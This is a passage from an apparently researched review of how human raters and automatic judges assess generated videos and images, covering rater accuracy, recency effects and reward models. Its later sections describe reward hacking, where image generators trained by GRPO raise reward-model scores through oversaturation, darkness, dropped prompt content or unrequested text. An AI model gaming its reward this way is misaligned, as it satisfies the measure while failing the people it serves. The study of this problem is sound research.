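Their own figures show a more consistent decline. Raters' accuracy fell significantly as videos got longer for five of the ten faults: changed contrast, frozen motion, halved resolution, mirrored scenes and missing clips. With ten tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in every two such studies. The accuracy of GPT-5, the strongest automatic judge, fell significantly for only three faults.

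A correlation shows how steadily accuracy fell as videos got longer, but not how far. For frozen motion, the fall must have been modest because overall accuracy was 95.9%. Even if raters made no errors on the shorter half of the videos, they were correct on about 92% of the longer half. For missing clips, by the same calculation, accuracy could have fallen from 100% to 69%.

Raters may have watched a smaller share of the longer videos, or concentrated less. But the faults were also sparser in those videos. Five ten-second clips fill 17% of a five-minute video and 0.7% of a two-hour one, so a rater who samples a few passages of the longer video is less likely to see a fault. Damaging a fixed share of every video would help to separate the effect of sparser faults from lapses of attention.

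### Automatic judges on the same pairs

The next table compares raters with three automatic judges. GPT-5 answered a question about the relevant quality, given still frames from both videos. CLIPScore measured how well the stills matched the description. VideoScore is a reward model trained on human ratings of short clips.

| Fault | Raters | GPT-5 | CLIPScore | VideoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
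| Object colours changed | 96.8% | 84.3% | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| Contrast changed | 96.5% | 90.1% | 56.4% | 52.5% |
| Motion frozen | 95.9% | 35.3% | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| Visual style changed | 95.2% | 88.9% | 53.2% | 65.7% |
| Background replaced | 95.0% | 98.9% | 68.6% | 71.2% |
| Resolution halved | 91.8% | 85.8% | 72.3% | 33.8% |
| Scenes mirrored | 88.2% | 59.7% | 55.1% | 49.6% |
| Order shuffled | 86.6% | 50.3% | 50.5% | 46.3% |
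| Objects erased | 86.6% | 72.0% | 76.0% | 66.0% |
| Clips missing | 84.7% | 51.3% | 57.4% | 34.5% |

GPT-5 did well on faults visible in a single frame and beat the raters on replaced backgrounds. Its accuracy was no better than guessing on missing clips and shuffled order.

GPT-5's failure on frozen motion probably comes from its input. Because of limits on input length, it received only the middle frame of each clip that the software detected. The researchers had frozen each affected clip on its middle frame, so the stills from the two versions should have been almost identical. Yet GPT-5 chose the frozen version nearly two-thirds of the time, when guessing would have produced about 50%. Freezing a clip may have changed where the software detected cuts, and therefore which stills GPT-5 saw.

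The input does less to explain the model's failures on order and missing content, because deleting a clip removes its still from the series and shuffling a clip puts its still in the wrong place. But to tell which version was right, the model had to match a long series of stills to a description of about 10,000 words.

VideoScore rated the damaged version higher about two-thirds of the time when colours were changed, resolution was halved or clips were missing. Matsuda and colleagues suspect that its built-in criteria did not match the qualities they were testing. That could explain rating the undamaged version higher about half the time, but a rate of 34% means that VideoScore's ratings tended to rise when these faults were present.

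Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, scored close to 50% on most faults, including 49.7% on replaced backgrounds. It may have been answering by position, because it judged every pair in both orders and a model that always picks the first video would score exactly 50%. When it described the stills and then compared the descriptions, its accuracy on replaced backgrounds rose to 73.0%.

GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL date from 2025, and CLIPScore and VideoScore are older. Newer judges may do better, especially if they can process whole clips instead of stills. But a generator trained with this version of GPT-5 as its judge would lose almost no reward by leaving out scenes and might gain some by freezing scenes.

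The researchers also checked whether artificial faults are a fair substitute for the faults in generated videos. In a small test with videos a few seconds long, they compared real videos with generated ones and with artificially damaged ones. The two comparisons ranked the automatic judges in similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But the test covered only how well videos matched their text, and it didn't compare human raters.

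### How long a clip has to be

When a fault is present throughout a clip, raters need very little time to judge it. Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues tested whether clips need to last the customary ten seconds (*On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment*, 2016). They trimmed four ten-second shots without cuts or sound to 7, 5, 3 and 1.5 seconds, then damaged every version with four levels of compression and one blur filter. Twenty-four students watched each damaged clip and its original back to back, in random order, and scored both on a 100-point scale.

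The researchers treated a larger gap between the two scores as greater accuracy. The average gap was 24 points. It was slightly but significantly smaller for clips of 1.5 seconds than for clips of 5, 7 or 10 seconds, which did not differ significantly from one another. Extra time helped most with moderate compression. Raters saw severe damage at once and had trouble seeing the mildest damage at any clip length.

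Of the 23 viewers in the analysis, 12 named five seconds as the shortest duration they felt comfortable judging, eight named three, and none needed the full ten seconds. The researchers recommend five-second clips for this kind of test if the content stays much the same throughout, which excludes most generated stories. Five seconds may be enough to judge sharpness, but a five-second excerpt can miss later events.

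Longer clips can also make viewers less critical. Mercer Moss and colleagues describe an earlier study in which clips of one to four minutes got higher quality scores than clips of 10 to 30 seconds. The researchers who ran that study suggested that viewers of the longer clips paid more attention to the content and less to the picture quality.

*Momentary Quality of Experience* (2014) reports a related effect with sound. Its participants accepted lower audio quality when a recording played continuously than when they heard it as shuffled segments with short pauses. They also accepted lower quality when the sound accompanied a picture. A developer who tests isolated excerpts may therefore spend effort on small faults that hardly bother anyone watching the whole video. But excerpts are useful for finding as many faults as possible, because people listen to them more critically.

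### The last moments and the worst ones

Faults in long videos usually come and go. Aldridge, Davidoff and colleagues (1995), in *Recency effect in the subjective assessment of digitally-coded television pictures*, noted that digital coding distorted busy scenes more than others, and that standard ten-second tests dealt poorly with this variation. When people give a whole video a single rating, they do not simply average its good and bad passages.

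Hands and Avons (2001) ran five experiments, reported in *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality*. Viewers rated a 30-second video lower when its worst passage came at the end than when it came at the beginning (a recency effect). The picture quality at the worst moment predicted ratings best, and the duration of a fault had little influence.

Hamberg and de Ridder modeled a similar effect in *Time-varying Image Quality*. Viewers rated a three-minute video continuously and also gave overall ratings to segments of 10 to 180 seconds. The model predicts a segment's overall rating from its continuous ratings, with exponentially less weight on earlier moments.

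Suppose that a moment's weight in a rater's overall verdict halves with every 20 seconds between that moment and the end of the video. In a one-minute clip, the last ten seconds would then get 33% of the total weight and the first ten 6%, compared with 17% each under equal weighting. A fault that lowers quality by two points for ten seconds would lower the verdict by 0.67 points if it came at the end of the clip, but by only 0.12 points if it came at the beginning.

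The model also uses a non-linear average, which can give severe faults extra influence. For example, let d be the severity of the fault at each moment, and let

overall severity = (average of d³)^(1/3)

Suppose a one-minute clip has a fault of severity 4 that lasts three seconds, and another has a fault of severity 1 that lasts thirty seconds. Their average severities over the minute are 0.2 and 0.5, so the first clip scores better. Averaging the cubes of severity and taking the cube root gives 1.47 and 0.79, so the second scores better. With this formula, doubling a fault's duration raises its overall severity by only 26%, much like the neglect of duration that Hands and Avons found.

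These formulas shouldn't be extended to a twenty-minute film. If a scene's weight halves with every 20 seconds before the end, a scene five minutes before the end would have almost no weight, yet viewers can remember a striking scene long afterwards. The experiments also tested picture quality, and a weak plot may affect ratings differently. Still, a vote between two long videos may depend heavily on how each one ended, so developers should be cautious about it.

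Whether a vote is invalid because it emphasizes a video's worst moments and ending depends on what the vote is for. If people remember films by those same parts, the vote may help predict which video they would recommend, but it is a poor measure of how many seconds of each video need repair.

### Rating during the video

One remedy for the recency effect is to have raters judge quality continuously while they watch. In the experiments by Hands and Avons, the effect disappeared from viewers' final ratings when they did this. Continuous rating may have made viewers pay equal attention to every passage, or given them a record of their opinions to draw on at the end.

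Borowiak, Reiter and Svensson (2012), in *Quality evaluation of long duration audiovisual content*, gave participants a control for adjusting the video quality instead of a rating scale. The quality dropped from time to time, and participants restored it whenever they noticed. This method records what quality people want and how quickly they react to a drop.

The same team used this method with a 30-minute clip whose sound quality varied. Participants' demands and reaction times stayed fairly constant throughout, with no sign that they became careless or more tolerant. In further experiments, participants noticed changes more easily when the sound and picture deteriorated together. The constant reaction times may depend on the method, because people who control the quality have more reason to keep paying attention than raters who only give a verdict at the end. The researchers found that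 participants were more sensitive to changes when they could influence the quality.

Another remedy is to divide the video into segments and collect a judgment for each, as DenseDPO did with one-second segments. The developer then chooses how to combine the judgments, so a bad ending counts for more than a bad beginning only if the developer gives it more weight. Segment judgments also give the generator feedback on where it went wrong.

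But neither remedy suits every fault. When a scene is missing, there is no moment at which a viewer would use the control, and each remaining segment may be flawless. Shuffled scenes can also look fine one at a time. Missing and shuffled scenes were among the faults that raters in the SLVMEval test missed most often, and judging segments in isolation would make them even harder to catch. Developers could use segment ratings for picture faults and ask raters separately, after a full viewing, whether all the events happened and in the right order.

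### Questions that raters did not have to answer

Asking raters separate questions instead of asking for one overall verdict helps only if they can answer those questions. *LoCoT2V-Bench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 systems for generating longer videos, using detailed prompts with an average of six scenes. Its software scored the videos on many narrow qualities. As a check, three experienced raters then scored a random 5% of the videos from 1 to 5.

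The raters did not score every narrow quality. For example, they gave one overall score for how the video changed and moved, instead of six. For consistency over time, they judged only whether the characters and the background stayed the same. The researchers chose these questions because raters would find them more intuitive and could answer them more reliably than questions about semantic consistency or warping error, which is the pixel difference that remains between neighbouring frames after software has corrected for movement. A viewer may see this error as flicker but can hardly estimate its size over a whole video.

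This choice probably made the human scores more reliable, but it left some of the automatic scores with no separate human scores to check them against. Where the comparison was possible, automatic and human scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 for picture quality and 0.67 for the overall match to the prompt. The correlation was lower for consistency of characters (0.50) and backgrounds (0.51), and for motion and change (0.55). The 0.55 may somewhat overstate the agreement, because the researchers had used the same three raters' scores for 100 other videos to decide how to combine the six automatic measures.

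The lower correlations could mean that the software measures consistency badly, or that the raters judge it badly. If the average of three raters had a reliability of 0.6, even software that measured true quality perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.77, the square root of 0.6. With a reliability of 0.3, the limit would be 0.55, barely above the figures for characters and backgrounds. Having a second group of three raters score the same videos would show which limit applies.

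## Image reward models: what they learn from votes and what training does with them

When developers train an image generator on a reward model's scores, a surface feature can gain too much influence even if raters gave it little weight. The reward model may learn the wrong preferences from the votes, and training may then push the generator toward images that the reward model overrates.

### From votes to a trained generator

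Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, describe the usual way to train an image reward model. For each vote, the network scores the winning and losing images, and training lowers the Bradley–Terry loss

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

where r is the score and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so no particular score marks an image as good enough.

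Developers then train the generator on these scores. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The generator makes a group of images from one prompt, often 8 or 24. Random choices during noise removal make them differ.
2. The reward model scores each image.
3. The software converts each score into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
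4. The software adjusts the generator so that images with positive advantages become more likely and the others less likely. A cap on each adjustment, and often a penalty for moving away from the original generator, limits the change.

No rater sees the images during training. At first, the images usually improve as the reward model's scores rise. Reward hacking begins when the scores keep rising but the images stop improving or get worse. Developers can't detect this from the scores alone, so they need a measure that training did not use, such as new votes from raters.

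### Rising scores, worsening images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained the open image generator FLUX.1-dev to score highly on HPSv2, the reward model built from HPD v2's votes. The images' scores kept rising, but at around step 160 their quality began to collapse and they became severely oversaturated. Training with another reward model, UnifiedReward, gradually made the images unnaturally dark instead. A general liking for strong colours among raters might explain the oversaturation, but not the darkness.

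Other preference scores did not reveal the problem, so checking one preference model with another is a weak safeguard. The HPSv2-trained generator scored slightly higher than the original on PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer. Only tests of whether images contained what was specified in the prompt showed a decline, from 61.3 to 58.8 out of 100 on the researchers' own benchmark.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, University of California, Los Angeles, January 2026) compared the effects of different rewards on the same generator, Janus-Pro. HPSv2 again led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. The paper also tested Grounding DINO, which detects objects, and ORM, a language model tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Both led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety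 and realism. Combining HPSv2 with Grounding DINO gave steadier improvement, but the images still looked oversaturated.

After training with any of the rewards, the generator still produced artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which people had labelled one image as free of artifacts and the other as faulty. The table shows which image each scorer rated higher.

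| Scorer | Artifact-free image | Tie | Faulty image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic scorer | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPSv2's result was close to chance, and the aesthetic scorer tended to score the faulty image higher. Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both images the same score. Tied or near-random scores do not train the generator to avoid artifacts.

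HPSv2's raters were told to rank badly distorted images lower, so its failure is hard to blame on them. However, the artifacts they saw came from older generators and may have looked different. ImageReward was also trained on people's rankings and did much better, so a model can learn something about artifacts from votes.

The researchers then built a separate artifact score by using only about 200 labelled images to refine the question they put to a vision-language model. Adding this score to HPSv2 during training raised the smaller Janus-Pro model's realism, as judged by GPT-4o, from 0.45 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. The researchers consider this drop an expected result of less exaggerated colour.

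### How tiny score gaps become large

Wang and colleagues blame reward hacking largely on dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose a reward model gives four similar images scores of 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283. The standard deviation is about 0.0011, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 would produce the same advantages, so a gap of 0.003 between the highest and lowest scores pushes the generator as strongly as a gap of 0.3.

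These pushes mostly cancel over many prompts if the tiny gaps are random, but they add up if the gaps come from a consistent bias, such as a slightly higher score for slightly stronger colours. A bias too small to affect a ranking of generators can then direct training whenever the images in a group are otherwise alike.

The researchers instead propose comparing every pair of images in a group and rewarding each image by its share of wins. They argue that this prevents the amplification because shares of wins are more spread out than scores. However, the division in their own formula removes the extra spread. Four images in a clear order win none, a third, two-thirds and all of their comparisons, which again gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

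Win rates limit the reward for an extreme image. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above seven nearly identical ones has an advantage of about 2.6. If the reward is instead the share of wins and the images have a clear order, the best image has an advantage of only about 1.5, however far ahead it is. This may be why the method helps.

A control experiment suggests that converting a reward model's scores into win rates helps. With UnifiedReward still as the reward model, the conversion largely removed the drift towards dark images. The votes behind the model had not changed, so they can't have been the whole cause of the drift. On the benchmark of prompt content, the conversion raised the result only from 63.6 to 64.3, while replacing UnifiedReward with a model designed to compare pairs raised it to 69.5.

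Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of random errors by reversing 10% of the pairwise results during training. The generator kept about 81% of its gain on the same benchmark. Real votes are usually noisier. Two raters who each made errors 10% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs, whereas raters in HPD v2 agreed on about 65% of pairs from similar generators.

### Better use of the same votes

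In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer two other explanations for reward hacking. One is that the highest score an image can reach depends on the prompt, which they showed by scoring 50 images for each of 20 prompts. Once a prompt's images are near that limit, further training may raise the score mainly through shortcuts.

The other explanation is that reward models that predict human votes less accurately are easier to exploit. In the researchers' test, CLIP predicted 60.3% of votes, HPS 72.9%, and two stronger models about 88%. After 400 steps of training with CLIP as the only reward, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, but the HPS score had fallen by 2.8% and the score from one of the stronger models by 4.4%. The rewards therefore conflict, but one training run can't establish that lower accuracy makes a reward model easier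 to exploit.

Results from Kao and colleagues complicate the claim about accuracy. They took 256 image pairs from the data behind HPSv3 and had a vision-language model explain why people might have preferred each winner. They extracted written rules from these explanations and kept the ones that best predicted the votes. A second vision-language model applied the rules to new images, and the reward was a weighted sum of its answers.

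These rules predicted 63.9% of test votes from HPSv3's own dataset, while HPSv3 itself predicted 74.0%. But the rules were better for training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On a benchmark of prompt content, the original generator scored 61.0. Training on HPSv3 lowered this to 58.8, and training on the rules raised it to 62.7. With longer prompts, the original generator scored 64.0, compared with 62.6 after training on HPSv3 and 66.9 after training on the rules.

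The rules did outperform HPSv3 on unfamiliar pairs from another benchmark (62.5% against 59.4%). Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs may matter more, because training can take a generator far from the images that people voted on. For example, after 500 steps of training with HPSv3, a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball produced an image with a person who wasn't in the prompt, and the image still got a high score.

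People also preferred images from the generator trained on the rules. Thirty raters each saw images from four versions of the generator for 20 prompts, and they chose the rule-trained version 44.8% of the time, where chance would give 25%. The reported margin of error of about four points seems to treat all 600 choices as independent. With only 20 prompts, the true uncertainty is larger.

This experiment suggests that the votes used to train HPSv3 contain useful information that HPSv3 does not pass on to the generator. But the vision-language models that wrote and applied the rules had already learned a great deal about images, and some of the improvement may have come from that instead of the votes.

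### Popularity and faithfulness on Arena

Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt and vote between images from two unnamed generators. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked in *Arena-T2I Hard* whether the generators that win these votes also follow prompts closely. They selected 310 especially demanding prompts from the site, averaging about 430 words. A language model turned each prompt into about 30 yes/no questions, and a vision-language model answered them for each image.

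Some questions depend on others. The checklist for a red cat sitting on a blue chair has five questions: is there a cat, is it red, is there a chair, is it blue, and is the cat on the chair? If the image shows a blue chair but no cat, the software automatically marks the cat's colour and position as wrong, and the image scores 2 out of 5. Without this rule, a red cushion on the chair might get credit for the cat's colour.

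The best of 11 commercial systems satisfied 85.5% of the questions and the worst 52.3%. Recraft V4 was fourth on faithfulness but 29th on Arena's leaderboard, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 was 15th on the leaderboard and next to last on faithfulness. Ban and colleagues call the leaderboard a weak proxy for faithfulness and infer that people sometimes favor looks over faithfulness.

The leaderboard is still informative about faithfulness, with a rank correlation of about 0.64 between Arena score and faithfulness across the 11 systems. The checklist prompts were about four times as long as typical Arena prompts. A voter would have to answer about 60 questions to check every detail in two images, so many of the missed details may reflect limited attention rather than a preference for beauty.

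The same researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several reward models, including one version that combined PickScore with the checklist. People compared that version's images with those from the other versions, casting 1,899 votes, and the combined version won 64.1% overall. The table shows its results against five opponents. The third column gives a Bradley–Terry estimate of how each opponent would do against the untrained generator, and the last shows how Gemini 3 Flash judged the same comparison.

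| Opponent's training | Votes for combined version | Estimated human votes for opponent against untrained generator | AI judge, opponent against untrained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | — | — |
| PickScore | 56.2% | 50% | 52.2% |
| HPSv3 | 63.0% | 43% | 32.9% |
| Four preference reward models together | 70.2% | 35% | 38.2% |
| ImageReward | 95.5% | 6% | 32.8% |

If these estimates are right, training on reward models built from human votes often produced images that people liked less than the originals. The 43% for HPSv3 is uncertain, because each comparison had only about 300 votes, but the results for ImageReward and the four-model combination are well below 50%. Combining preference models did not cancel their faults. The researchers think the models share an aesthetic bias, which the combination amplifies.

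People rejected the ImageReward version far more often than the AI judge did. That version's checklist score on the demanding prompts was almost the same as the untrained generator's (33.1% and 32.8%), so the problem was probably how the images looked rather than missing objects. A checklist of the prompt's contents can therefore fail to detect a collapse in visual quality that people notice.

The same reward model can also affect two generators differently. Training on HPSv3 lowered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's checklist score from 32.8% to 28.1% but raised FLUX.1-dev's from 44.6% to 46.8%.

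### Training on about five million votes

In October 2026, Ban, Hsu and colleagues reported a much larger experiment in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Their reward model learned from about five million Arena votes on images from more than 100 generators. They first removed careless voters and poor prompts. During training, they also made small random changes to each image's brightness, contrast and colour so that the scores would depend less on them.

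The researchers used this model to train two generators, FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4, on 10,000 Arena prompts. They then added two checklists. The first measured faithfulness as in *Arena-T2I Hard*. The second penalized unwanted additions, such as scenery behind an object that should have a plain background. The second checklist applied only to the 31% of prompts that a language model had classified as strict. Other prompts, such as a request for a country road in an Impressionist style, leave room for additions like flowers or a passer-by.

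Two AI judges compared each trained generator with its untrained version on 1,000 other prompts. The table shows how often the trained version won.

| Reward | FLUX.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash | FLUX.2, GPT-5.4 | Ideogram 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Ideogram 4, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote-based reward model | 50.7% | 41.7% | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| Faithfulness checklist | 36.6% | 36.7% | — | — |
| Reward model and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% | 40.1% | 57.9% |
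| Reward model, faithfulness and unwanted additions | 64.2% | 56.1% | 55.3% | 62.3% |

With the vote-based reward alone, FLUX.2 did not improve and Ideogram 4 got much worse. All the Ideogram 4 runs also rewarded correct rendering of requested text, so even the first row shows slightly more than the effect of votes. For FLUX.2, the Gemini judge rated faithfulness below its original level, and it kept falling, while aesthetic quality held steady or improved. FLUX.2 was apparently raising its score by making attractive images that left out requested content.

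Training on the faithfulness checklist alone gave even worse results, so reward hacking can happen without human votes. The images lost detail and sometimes the requested style. When training combined the checklist with the reward model, the generator could satisfy the checklist by making objects too obvious. For example, one prompt asked for toys that appeared only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the trained generator added a solid wooden horse on the table.

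The combined reward did better than votes alone with all the AI judges, but how much each part contributed depended on the judge. For FLUX.2, adding the checklist for unwanted additions increased the win rate by 5.3 points with Gemini as the judge, but by only 0.4 with GPT-5.4. The judges' criteria mostly concerned the prompt and any text in the image, which may have favoured generators trained on checklists.

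The researchers picked the best of five saved versions from each run using the same 1,000 prompts, so the win rates are probably somewhat high. They also ran each experiment only once.

### Live votes and two new faults

In a more independent test, Arena's visitors voted on the new generators without knowing which they were. FLUX.2 scored 1133 before training and 1190 after training with the reward model and both checklists. A final version, described below, scored 1202. Its 69-point lead over the untrained version corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons. The margin of error on that lead is about 19 points, so the improvement is clear, but the 12-point difference between the two trained versions could be chance.

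Ideogram 4 rose from 1204 to 1224, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The live results show that people preferred the combined training to no training. Visitors did not vote on the generators trained only on the vote-based reward, so the results do not show how much people would have disliked those.

Ban and colleagues examined 205 cases in which the trained FLUX.2 had failed and found two recurring faults. In some images, the generator had added garbled text that the prompt did not ask for, such as strings of letters on a napkin. In others, it had replaced the requested style with photorealism, so that a prompt for a storybook illustration in the manner of Elsa Beskow, for example, produced something close to a photograph.

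The researchers built a detector for each fault. The text detector examines one image, while the photorealism detector compares it with an image from the untrained generator, because it is hard to tell from a single picture whether the style has drifted. If an image's preference reward, after normalization, is z, and v is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the new reward is

z − v × max(z, 0)

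A faulty image with z = 1.2 therefore gets a reward of 0, while one with z = −0.5 keeps its negative reward. Images without faults get no bonus, because a bonus would give the generator another target to exploit. Rewarding clean images directly produced a win rate of 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for this rule.

The detectors did not raise the overall win rate, which had been 64.2% without them, but the share of comparisons that the generator won because of clean text rose from 3% to 9%. The final version averaged the weights of the generators trained with and without the detectors, and its win rate was 66.0%. Those two generators had tended to fail on different prompts. One lost on 204 prompts and the other on 234, but only 92 of these were the same.

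### What more votes changed

To see how much the number of votes mattered, Ban and colleagues repeated the combined training of FLUX.2 with earlier versions of their reward model. The trained generator won 53.7% of comparisons when the reward model had been trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% at 100,000, 61.1% at 500,000 and 64.2% at about 5.6 million. The researchers describe this as a consistent gain from more data.

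The first tenfold increase clearly helped. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the results at 100,000 and 500,000 are indistinguishable, and the last gain is probably real but not certain. All four generators also trained with both checklists, so the figures don't show how well they would have done with votes alone at each size.

A larger doubt is whether ten times as many votes produced a better generator, because the two judges disagree. PickScore is an older and smaller model that learned from about a tenth as many votes as Arena's reward model. When it replaced Arena's model in the same recipe, the Gemini judge's figure fell from 64.2% to 58.1%, but GPT-5.4's rose from 56.1% to 61.1%.

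More votes did not remove the need for the checklists. The reward model trained on all the votes still led FLUX.2 to neglect its prompts when used without the checklists, and still made Ideogram 4 worse. The garbled text and the drift to photorealism also appeared with this model, even though training included both checklists. The researchers did not count these two faults for the smaller sets of votes, so the effect of more votes on them is unknown.

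### Raters, pairs or training

Surface features could come to dominate because raters favour them, because of which pairs the raters saw, or because of how the votes are used in the reward model and in training.

Some evidence suggests that raters contribute to the problem. HPD v2's instructions told raters to put looks before faithfulness, and Arena's voters ranked some unfaithful generators above more faithful ones. Collecting more votes would not correct a preference that raters share. But raters cannot be the only cause, because people preferred the version trained on both PickScore and the checklist to the one trained on PickScore alone, and they overwhelmingly rejected the images that training with ImageReward had encouraged.

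Some faults may still begin with a mild preference among raters. People may like slightly stronger colours but dislike extreme ones. If the votes include only ordinary images, a reward model can learn that more colour is better without learning that too much is worse. In that case, the raters judge every pair correctly, and the fault arises because no pair includes extreme colours.

The choice of pairs could also explain the two faults in FLUX.2. Arena's visitors compare images from different generators, so a reward model can learn to recognize the style of the strong ones. If strong generators tend to produce realistic images with readable text, realism and text may raise the score even where nobody asked for them. This explanation is untested. The best evidence that the choice of pairs matters comes from video, where matching the motion within each pair prevented much of the loss of movement.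 No experiment described here matched colour, text or realism within pairs of images.

The evidence is strongest for the reward model and the training as causes of these faults. The object detector and the faithfulness checklist both led to reward hacking, though neither used preference votes. Converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates reduced the drift to dark images without changing the votes behind the scores. Training with HPSv3 made one generator less faithful and another slightly more faithful, which the votes alone can't explain. Reward models also misjudge images that people judge accurately, such as the faulty images in the UCLA test and the typical but unfaithful ones in the study by Roy and colleagues.

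That evidence does not show how much each cause contributes, because most of the experiments changed several things at once. A developer could learn more by training a generator on votes alone, then asking raters from the same site to compare its images with the original generator's, using the same question. If the raters prefer the new images despite missing objects or excessive colour, the reward model has learned what they want, and the developer should change the question. If they reject the new images, the reward model has mispredicted their preferences, and the developer could add these votes to its training data and repeat the process. If the fault then disappears, the original votes probably lacked pairs that showed it. If it remains, the developer should look for the cause in the reward model or the training method.
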